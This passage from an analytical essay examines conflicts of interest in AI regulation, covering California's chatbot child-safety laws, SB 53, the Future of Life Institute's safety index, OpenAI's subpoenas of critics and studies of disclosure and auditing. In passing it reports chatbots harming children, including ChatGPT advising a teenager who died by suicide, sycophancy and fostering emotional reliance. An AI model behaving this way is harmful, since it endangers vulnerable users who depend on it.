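California's recent rules on children and chatbots are a harder case, because OpenAI helped promote an early version and several of its critics supported a later one. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had sponsored that bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

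Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot initiative that took much of its language from the vetoed bill, as MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* notes. The official summary, the Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), describes a ban on giving children AI products that pose an "unacceptable risk", including some companion chatbots, and a ban on smartphones in schools.

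That December, the lawyer Hiltachk filed a competing initiative backed by OpenAI, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025). Its rules for chatbots were those of SB 243, which was already law. The general provisions at the end added that legislators could amend the measure only by a two-thirds vote, and that if it won more votes than Common Sense Media's initiative, the "California Kids AI Safety Act", the latter would be void. Compared with existing law, the measure would have protected children no better and made stricter rules harder to pass, though a voter who read only its safety rules could have taken it for a proposal to protect children. Critics called it manipulative, according to CalMatters.

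In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their separate measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children, give parents controls and submit to independent audits. CalMatters reports that the merger dropped the ban on phones in schools and a ban on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

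The filing history of the merged act does not reliably show who wrote it. Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) is formally OpenAI's, since it is labelled as an amendment to the December initiative and came from the same law firm. But most of its duties were not in the December text, and Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the measure itself and that OpenAI was supporting it. Without the drafts they exchanged, outsiders cannot tell which side proposed or weakened a given clause.

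### What critics disliked about the merged act

Common Sense Media called the act the country's most comprehensive effort on AI safety for young people. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called it a significant breakthrough, but he thought legislators should deal with the matter because a voter-approved law would be hard to revise. Other child-safety groups opposed the act. In March 2026 EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition argued that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. It also objected to the measure's origin, writing, "A company with this record does not get to write the rules". By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

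The act's text supports the complaints about its content. It defined the "severe harm" that companies had to guard against as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. If a chatbot left a child severely depressed but not physically injured, that would not have counted. Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, so families could not sue over a breach, though they could still sue for actual harm under other state laws.

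There was also a dispute about who was campaigning for the act. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, relaying an investigation by the San Francisco Standard, reports that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety organisations for support without mentioning OpenAI, which the Standard said was its only funder. One nonprofit leader who found out afterwards described "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI's role was public in a sense, since a state disclosure form from January (OpenAI, 2026) listed the coalition under a registered name that included the words "sponsored by OpenAI" and gave the address of the law firm that had filed the initiative. But an organisation answering an email about child safety was unlikely to look there.

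The secrecy affected the value of the endorsements, though not the merits of any clause of the act. A long list of children's groups looks like evidence that people whose interests differ from the sponsor's have examined and approved a proposal. But if the sponsor chose which groups to ask and hid its own role, some of them may have examined the proposal less carefully than they would have had they known.

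### How legislators rewrote it

After Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the ballot campaign, legislators took up the subject in SB 1119. They were open about its origin. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, explains that the bill's authors wanted to build on the initiative's framework. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting advice from ChatGPT.

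The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), repeats parts of the merged act almost word for word. Of the 16 words that define a "child safety policy", 14 are in the act in the same order. Both texts forbid chatbots to ask children for "expenditures framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", a phrase two writers would be unlikely to come up with independently. The definitions of the central terms show what the legislators kept and changed.

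| Term | Merged act, January 2026 | SB 1119, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety policy | A public document on measures to reduce child safety risks | The same |
| Parental controls | Features such as "usage limits, feature restrictions, or transparency tools" | The same |
| Child safety risk | A foreseeable risk of "severe harm" | A foreseeable risk of "covered harm" |
| The harm that counts | Significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasion of privacy, or illegal discrimination |

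The legislators kept the terms but changed the harm those terms cover. This is almost the reverse of what happened to *Pandas*, whose revisers replaced the term and kept the definition. Since companies have to assess and reduce every "child safety risk", that one change widened many of the duties in the law. A program that looked only for shared text would rate the two documents as very similar and miss the change.

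A smaller edit had a similar effect. The merged act was meant to stop chatbots from encouraging a child's "exclusive reliance" on them for emotional support. The signed law drops "exclusive", so a chatbot that encourages a child to rely on it for emotional support breaks the rule even if it also tells the child to talk to friends.

The next table follows some of the main provisions through three versions.

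| Provision | OpenAI's initiative, December 2025 | Merged act, January 2026 | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits | A reminder every three hours | Parents can set limits | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Independent audits | None | Every year | Every two years, with the first by 2029 |
| What the attorney general receives | Nothing | The full audit report | A summary, and the full report on request if there is cause |
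| Lawsuits by injured families | Allowed | Not for breaches of the new duties | Allowed for actual harm from breaches of the main safeguards |
| Highest fine | None | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child |

SB 1119 corrects the provisions on harms, time limits and lawsuits that EPIC and its allies had complained about. But its audit rules are weaker than those in the merged act that OpenAI backed. Audits start later and happen less often, companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, and the bill drops the plan to let approved researchers study anonymised audit data. A reader who assumed that everything OpenAI had supported was bad for children would have missed that SB 1119 lost some of the earlier act's merits along with its faults.

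### Who asked for the changes

The legislators who rewrote the rules had different interests from OpenAI's. One of the bill's authors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had written the stricter bill that OpenAI's lobbyists fought in 2025. But they were also under pressure from the industry. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) told senators in April that it would oppose the bill unless they amended it, though it preferred the legislature to a ballot measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists seven of the coalition's complaints about the June version, and the signed text moved towards the coalition on five:

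- Companies no longer have to repeat their risk assessments every year, only before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot.
- The attorney general no longer writes the rules for audits.
- The law no longer expressly allows punitive damages, though courts may still grant "any other relief" they think proper.
- Companies may use children's data for a few listed purposes, such as providing the service or keeping users safe.
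- The ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers became a ban on disproportionate praise or flattery.

The coalition failed to remove the bill's reference to severe psychological harm, which it called nearly impossible to interpret, or the rule against chatbots trying to diagnose children. Campaigners also got some of what they wanted when, after the July hearing, legislators responded to calls to prohibit simulated intimacy by adding a ban on expressing romantic interest in a child. Who benefits from a request doesn't always show who made it. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that wanted a stronger bill, also asked for audits every two years instead of every year.

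The best evidence that SB 1119 left the initiative's faults behind is that some of the initiative's critics supported the bill. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported criticism of the initiative from the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, and Children Now had found "numerous loopholes" in it. Both groups were listed as supporters of the bill by July. They had good reason to notice if legislators were only repackaging the initiative. Their support is weaker evidence about the final text, because it came before the changes that the industry won over the summer.

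OpenAI supported the bill as well. Its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), presented the bill as building on OpenAI's own work, including the merged act, and described similar protections already in ChatGPT for Teens. A company that already does most of what a law requires will spend less on compliance than competitors starting from nothing, which is a reason to check the provisions that OpenAI singled out for praise.

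One of these is about memory, a chatbot's use of past conversations in new ones. The June version would have deleted a child's conversations within 48 hours by default. The signed law switches memory off by default for younger children, but lets companies offer it to 16- and 17-year-olds if they have safeguards to keep it from weakening their other protections. OpenAI argued that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns and support learning. The safety argument does little to justify the exception for older teenagers, because the law's definition of memory already excludes information that a company needs to keep a child safe. The learning argument may justify it if memory helps students enough to be worth the risk, but OpenAI's letter gives no evidence that it does.

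### From company policies to state laws

The rules for the most powerful AI models also began with the companies. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, promising to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks over the next eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks, set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

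In 2025 California became the first state to require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, when Newsom signed SB 53. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces SB 53 to an independent report by scholars whom the state had asked for guidance. Carnegie had an interest in calling the report independent, because its president at the time was one of the report's three leaders. But it is right that the law did not come straight from the companies. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had also written SB 1047, which OpenAI and much of the industry opposed.

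New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and both take effect at the start of 2027. The table compares the Seoul commitments with the three laws.

| Duty | Seoul commitments, 2024 | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Promised | Required in all three states |
| Set risk thresholds | Each company chooses its own | California also leaves the choice to the company |
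| Protect unreleased models from theft | Promised | California requires companies to describe how they do it |
| Stop if risks cannot be kept below the threshold | Promised | Not required in California or New York |
| Report serious incidents to the government | Not included | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Protect whistleblowers | Not included | Required in California |
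| Pay fines | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York |

The duties in the first three rows copy what leading companies already did or had promised to do. Legislators added the last three, which companies would have the least reason to volunteer. Illinois also requires independent audits from 2028, which the companies had left optional.

The companies' most demanding promise did not become law. At Seoul they said they would not build or release a model that they could not make safe enough. California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but does not specify when it must stop. The New York legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill only on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments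 removed that ban and brought the act close to SB 53. In one important respect, then, these laws require less than the companies had said they would do, so they did not simply copy the companies' policies.

The companies' lobbying is not consistent either. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to avoid duplicating the EU's Code of Practice, which it had just agreed to sign. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked the state for more regulation a year later, after incidents in which its own models had shown how capable AI had become at hacking. A reader who treated every provision OpenAI supported as a concession to industry would have had to reverse their position on regulation within a year.

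### What the laws changed and what they left to the companies

Legislators changed the companies' definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, described catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death of or severe harm to many people. SB 53 sets the threshold at $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, in a single incident. Forrest looked for a real change of definition like this in *Pandas* and did not find one.

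The kinds of danger SB 53 covers are much more familiar. They are mainly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are also the main subjects of the companies' frameworks. Bias and harm to children are missing, as they were from most of those frameworks. There is a separate reason for this choice, since the risks it covers could kill many people at once, and California deals with children's safety in other laws. But SB 53, like the EU's Code, is not independent evidence that the companies picked the right dangers.

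The thresholds have changed least. A company has to say at what point a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but SB 53 does not set that point. A developer could relabel its voluntary 2024 policy a "frontier AI framework", add the sections the law requires, and leave every threshold unchanged.

Moving a threshold from a company's voluntary policy into a framework under SB 53 differs from the relabelling of *Pandas*, which changed neither the book's claims nor its use in the classroom. The threshold may keep its wording, but the company can now be fined for ignoring it. The law also forbids the company to make materially false statements about how it is managing catastrophic risks. People therefore have more reason than before to believe that a company will do what its framework says.

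Outsiders have no better grounds for believing that the threshold is in the right place. No legislator or regulator chose it or had the power to reject it, and the only reasons for it come from the developer. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it raises a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, outsiders can at least see the change and ask whether the justification would persuade someone with no stake in the release.

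## Whether an advocacy group's stake counts like a developer's

Many outsiders who scrutinise developers' safety frameworks also have a stake. Campaign groups grade companies' safety work and help draft the laws that govern those companies. Some, like Corporate Europe Observatory, trace lobbyists' influence on those laws. Few profit from what they find, but most want the public to reach a particular conclusion. Medical researchers have argued for years about whether commitment to a cause biases research the way money does.

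### White hat bias

In 2010 the obesity researchers Mark Cope and David Allison coined the term "white hat bias" for distorting evidence to serve ends that seem righteous. They looked at how later papers described two trials, both with mixed results, of programmes to cut young people's consumption of sugary drinks. More than two-thirds of the papers that cited the trials exaggerated the evidence that drinking less of these products reduces weight. If the writers had only been careless, we would expect about as many papers to understate the effect as to exaggerate it.

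The counts show the direction of the errors but not the motive behind them. Some writers may have copied a mistaken summary from one another, or wanted a striking fact for an introduction. Cope and Allison also disclosed money from food and drink companies, which benefit if people distrust research on sugar. But anyone can check their finding by reading the two trials and the papers that cite them.

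Others think moral commitment may be a worse conflict of interest than money. *Beyond Money*, an article about doctors who refuse to provide treatments on grounds of conscience, suggests that moral interests may be the "more potent source of conflict", because people want to keep their integrity and the respect of those who share their views. A campaign group's employee who concluded that the group's main concern was exaggerated could lose friends as well as a job. According to *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines, counts holding office in an advocacy group as a possible non-financial interest.

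Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, take the other side. Lisa Bero is the researcher who wanted Cochrane to rate trials by their funding. She and Quinn Grundy describe a Scottish judge who, in a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco, considered the company's paid experts less biased than unpaid experts who had devoted their careers to the subject. They argue that if every belief, ambition and past experience is a conflict of interest, everyone has one, and institutions will give up on managing the financial kind. They propose three ways to recognise a real conflict:

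- **People can in principle get rid of it.** A researcher can sell shares in a company but cannot shed an education.
- **It pushes results in a consistent direction.** Industry money tends to favour the sponsor's product, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a debate.
- **Its influence can spread well beyond one person.** A sponsor can pay many researchers and publicise their work.

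They also cite an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees. Whenever an expert stepped aside because of an "intellectual" conflict, the committee's decision favoured industry, and no expert had ever been excluded for supporting a drug. A rule that excludes people with strong opinions can therefore end up excluding only critics.

Knowing whether people can give up an interest helps in deciding what to do about it, but not in judging how much it biases them. A belief that someone can't give up may distort a study as badly as owning shares. It matters more to a reader which result a sponsor wants and how widely it can spread its view, and a large campaign group is much like a commercial sponsor in both respects. A campaign group's preferred result is usually easier to predict than an AI developer's, and a group with a big budget can also pay many people to repeat its view.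 Bero and Grundy's argument is therefore a better defence of individual scientists with strong opinions than of organisations that pay for research to support a campaign.

To take account of this, readers need a fair way to decide who is an activist. In *Understanding the public voices and researchers speaking into the 5G narrative*, de Vocht and Albers (2024) defend an earlier study in which they sorted papers on mobile networks by their reported links to industry or campaigners. Critics accused them of labelling reputable independent scientists as activists, and they replied that they had classified papers by those links, not by what the scientists thought of 5G. This rule is sensible because it relies on links that readers can check instead of guesses about how strongly a scientist feels.

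### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, mainly AI. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It also grades AI companies twice a year. In its July *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first of nine with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

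The institute takes no money from AI companies or governments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Most of its wealth comes from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum and in 2021 gave the institute tokens that it sold for about $500 million. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he now disagrees with its turn to political campaigning, which he fears could end in authoritarian rules. The institute has kept campaigning, which is good evidence that its largest donor does not control it.

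Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's five directors and a past donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so the institute has a financial link to the company it ranked highest. The institute says Tallinn is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, and he was not among the graders.

The institute's staff chose 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection, and gathered evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The experts could disagree with the institute about the companies, but the institute had decided which questions the experts would answer.

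The institute's campaign is easiest to see in the Information Sharing domain. One indicator there is whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. To earn an A, a company must also advocate "stronger safety and accountability standards" in public and to legislators. A company that published everything about its models but opposed a badly written bill could lose marks for that opposition, even though its politics are separate from its openness.

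Two panellists helped create things that the index treats as evidence. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which helped draft California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, and the index records each company's position on that law. David Krueger initiated a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the index lists which companies' leaders signed it. The institute says it chose panellists with no conflicts of interest, but that is true of these two only if, as Bero and Grundy argue, commitment to a cause is not a conflict. Since the institute keeps individual grades confidential and not every panellist graded every domain, readers cannot tell whether either of them graded this domain.

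Readers can, however, estimate how much the institute's choice of domains matters by leaving one out and averaging the other five. The results are approximate because the institute publishes domain grades only as letters. On its scale, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7.

| Company | Published score | Without Information Sharing | Without Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
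| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Leaving out Information Sharing lowers the leaders' scores slightly, because that domain was one of their best. It does not change the order of the nine companies, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were almost tied. Endorsing the statement did not help much either. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one to sign it, and the company got a D in that domain.

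The Existential Safety domain, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, affects the overall grades more. No company got more than a D+ in it. Without it, Anthropic would have earned a B−, and the institute could not have reported that no company scored above a C+. The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this domain, but says prominent researchers consider such planning urgent. Including it is a judgement about what matters, much like OpenAI's decision to build a benchmark around paid work. Readers who disagree with that judgement can remove the domain, as the table does.

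Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* in 2025 that an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's index had not taken all of its safety work into account. The institute concedes part of this point, since companies control what they disclose and the index can't easily distinguish poor safety from poor transparency. It also says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A high grade from this campaign group depends partly on what the company reports about itself, so someone who discounts developers' reports should discount the grade as well.

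### Donors in common

Many of the organisations that evaluate AI or advise governments on it rely on the same few donors. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the largest, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its grantees have included Epoch AI, the evaluation group Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety and RAND. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, the institute has received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. Both amounts are small compared with Buterin's gift.

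In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through another nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the advisers would draw attention away from present harms towards speculative catastrophes, and favour rules that suited the leading companies. Moskovitz had invested in one of them, Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation. The Future of Life Institute similarly says in its *Frequently asked questions* that no donor except Tallinn has any role in its decisions.

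These replies address the charge that donors give orders. But a donor can have a large effect without giving any, by choosing whom to support, as the company that approached Freudenburg did. Suppose three evaluators each test a system with a method that flags 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 10 per cent of safe ones, and all three flag it. If their mistakes are independent, a reader who began with even odds should be 99.9 per cent sure that the system is dangerous. But suppose one donor picked all three because it liked the method they share, and they always make the same mistakes. Even if all three are honest, their reports together provide no more evidence than one, and the reader should be only 90 per cent sure.

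Checking whether the evaluators used different methods and data matters more than checking whether they share a donor. Their results also do not always suit a donor who worries about AI companies. Epoch AI, for example, largely confirmed the scores developers reported on science questions.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used subpoenas to try to find out who was paying its critics. In 2025 it sent them to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of its court battle with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company. OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

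Encode was one of the seven. It had worked on SB 53 and criticised OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Nathan Calvin, one of its lawyers, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private communications about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He denied that Musk had funded Encode or had anything to do with SB 53. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes at length a statement in which Calvin conceded that the company might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about funders and contacts with Musk.

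Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another watchdog group, said he would gladly have answered a question about funding from Musk with "man I wish". But the subpoena he received also asked for the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork while California and Delaware decided whether to approve its restructuring.

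Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's funding and ties to competitors were relevant because it had taken Musk's side early in the case. He said that serving subpoenas through a sheriff was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only asked that it match other standards. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, disagreed with the tactics. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power", though he also said that Musk was "certainly out to get us".

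The question about funding was fair, since regulators should have known if a competitor had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. But letters to legislators about a transparency bill would reveal Musk's money only if they mentioned him, and OpenAI could have demanded only those that did. In Dover, the parents' lawyers subpoenaed a publisher for drafts of the book at issue, whereas OpenAI demanded much of its critics' correspondence. Such a demand is far more expensive for a small nonprofit to meet than for OpenAI to make.

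Readers can't assume that an advocacy group is free of developers' money, whichever side it takes. OpenAI was the unnamed funder of the coalition that approached children's groups about its ballot measure. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it calls burdensome AI regulation. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

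### The TESCREAL argument

The critique of AI that most resembles the Dover plaintiffs' history of intelligent design concerns a framing, the idea that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities at least equal to a human's, is a natural goal for the field. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, traced this goal to eugenics in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. What they share, in Gebru and Torres's account, is the hope that technology will carry humanity to a radically better future. The argument has six main steps:

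1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.
2. The biologist Julian Huxley, later president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself.
3. Later transhumanists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, helped to start the other movements, which share many members and ideas.
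4. People from these movements founded or funded the leading AGI companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
5. The eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people survive in the movement to build AGI. Its systems therefore harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its members talk of safety and benefiting humanity.
6. Nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose, so researchers should build systems for specific tasks instead.

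The history of people and money is largely well documented, but it shows ancestry, as the Wedge Document did for intelligent design. To show that the content also survived, Gebru and Torres would need something like the definition that stayed the same in every draft of *Pandas*. There is some evidence of this kind. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's future, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the eugenicists' term for their worry that less intelligent people would have more children. But he thought the process was too slow to matter, and this worry is not part of the case for building AGI. The eugenicists' central idea was selective breeding, and a person can want a machine that does intellectual work without having any view about who should have children.

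Showing that AI systems harm marginalised groups requires evidence about the systems themselves. Some exists, such as the finding that larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English. That finding would be equally worrying if no AI researcher had any connection to transhumanism.

The argument about testing does not depend on the history either. Developers can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps hackers, but Gebru and Torres are right that testing cannot cover everything people might do with it. Whether that is a reason not to build the system depends on how bad the untested failures could be, not on a developer's opinion of eugenics.

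In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing form of transhumanism, compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored the movement's progressive supporters. Ozy Brennan, an effective altruist, objected in *Asterisk* magazine the following year that the label lumps together people who disagree about important questions. These critics are defending their own movements, but the disagreements are easy to verify. Some effective altruists work at AGI companies, and others want governments to stop those companies. Rejecting every idea with these origins would mean rejecting much of the case for building AGI and much of the case for banning it.

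### What each kind of sponsor can hide

A campaign group's aims are usually public, so readers know which of its findings to check hardest. The Future of Life Institute wants tighter control of AI companies, so a low grade from its panel is unsurprising. Its praise is more informative, as when the panel credited OpenAI with the broadest risk testing even though one panellist's organisation had been contesting a subpoena from the company. A developer's stake is harder to interpret, as the dispute over Anthropic's warnings showed.

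Developers also have far more unpublished evidence than campaigners do. The institute worked mostly from public documents, and it published its indicators, the evidence it gave the panel and the companies' survey answers. Readers can therefore find its mistakes, including trivial ones, such as giving OpenAI an overall C in the main table but a C+ in the text.

Campaigners can still be selective, by dropping a study that disappoints them or choosing questions they expect companies to answer badly. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, which makes it harder to adjust them to get a desired result. The two it added, on major safety incidents and military work, seem more likely to lower grades than to raise them, but both are reasonable topics. Any company that thinks the institute overlooked its best safety work can publish that work. Outsiders who suspect that a developer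 left out its worst test result usually cannot run the test themselves, because the developer controls access to the model.

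## What disclosure, outside testing and audits can repair

Developers control access to their models, but outsiders can press them to name their funders, describe their methods, let others repeat their tests, and open unpublished records to inspection. These remedies expose different choices. For example, when Epoch AI named OpenAI as FrontierMath's funder, readers learned who owned the problems but not whether o3's score was right. The holdout set was meant to check the score.

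### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it works only if people who know about a stake allow for it correctly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether they do in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. The experimenters disclosed the incentive for high estimates to only some of the volunteers whose advisers had it.

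| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimates, without the estimator's knowledge | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, with the estimator's knowledge | about $24 | about $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, with estimates about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 for those who did not know. But their advisers had raised the advice by about $4, which more than offset the extra scepticism. When estimators knew about the conflict, they earned less and advisers earned more.

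An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice can exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel entitled to exaggerate once the listener has had fair warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms and found that showing people unbiased advice next to the biased advice was a partial remedy. An independent test published beside a developer's own might help readers in the same way.

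Other laboratory experiments have found disclosure more effective, especially when advisers face feedback or sanctions. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the point matters for AI because staff who choose a test's tools or a framework's thresholds can usually give a sincere technical reason, which leaves a reader no obvious lie to look for.

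Companies also have reputations to protect, unlike a volunteer who advises a stranger once. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a similar coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary if advisers have to compete for clients. Competition helps most when clients can find out afterwards who was right, as they can by counting the coins in a jar. But the public may never learn how close an AI model came to helping someone build a weapon.

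In all these experiments, people learned about the adviser's stake from the disclosure but learned nothing more about the jar. Most readers of a safety framework already know that the developer wrote it. They would learn much more from how many tests the developer ran, what tools it gave the model and which thresholds it rejected.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A developer that discloses its methods still decides what to disclose. An auditor can inspect the evidence directly, but one whom the developer chooses and pays also has a stake in the result. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), found that the auditors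 systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while Duflo and colleagues put the true share at 59 per cent.

These audits were almost worthless as evidence. Of every 100 plants, 41 met the limit and 93 got a clean report. Even if all 41 were among those 93, a plant with a clean report had only a 44 per cent chance of complying, compared with 41 per cent for plants overall.

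The experiment covered 473 plants in two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 came under a new system, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent agencies to repeat a random selection of the measurements.
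- In the second year, they paid the auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. If the number of false clean reports on particulates fell by the same proportion, a reader of a clean report could be about 80 per cent sure that the plant complied. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

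Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. The bonus cannot have caused any improvement in the first year, but the other three changes began together. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, though, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. This is a good reason to look at how an AI auditor is hired and paid, and to worry less about the auditor's character.

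### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

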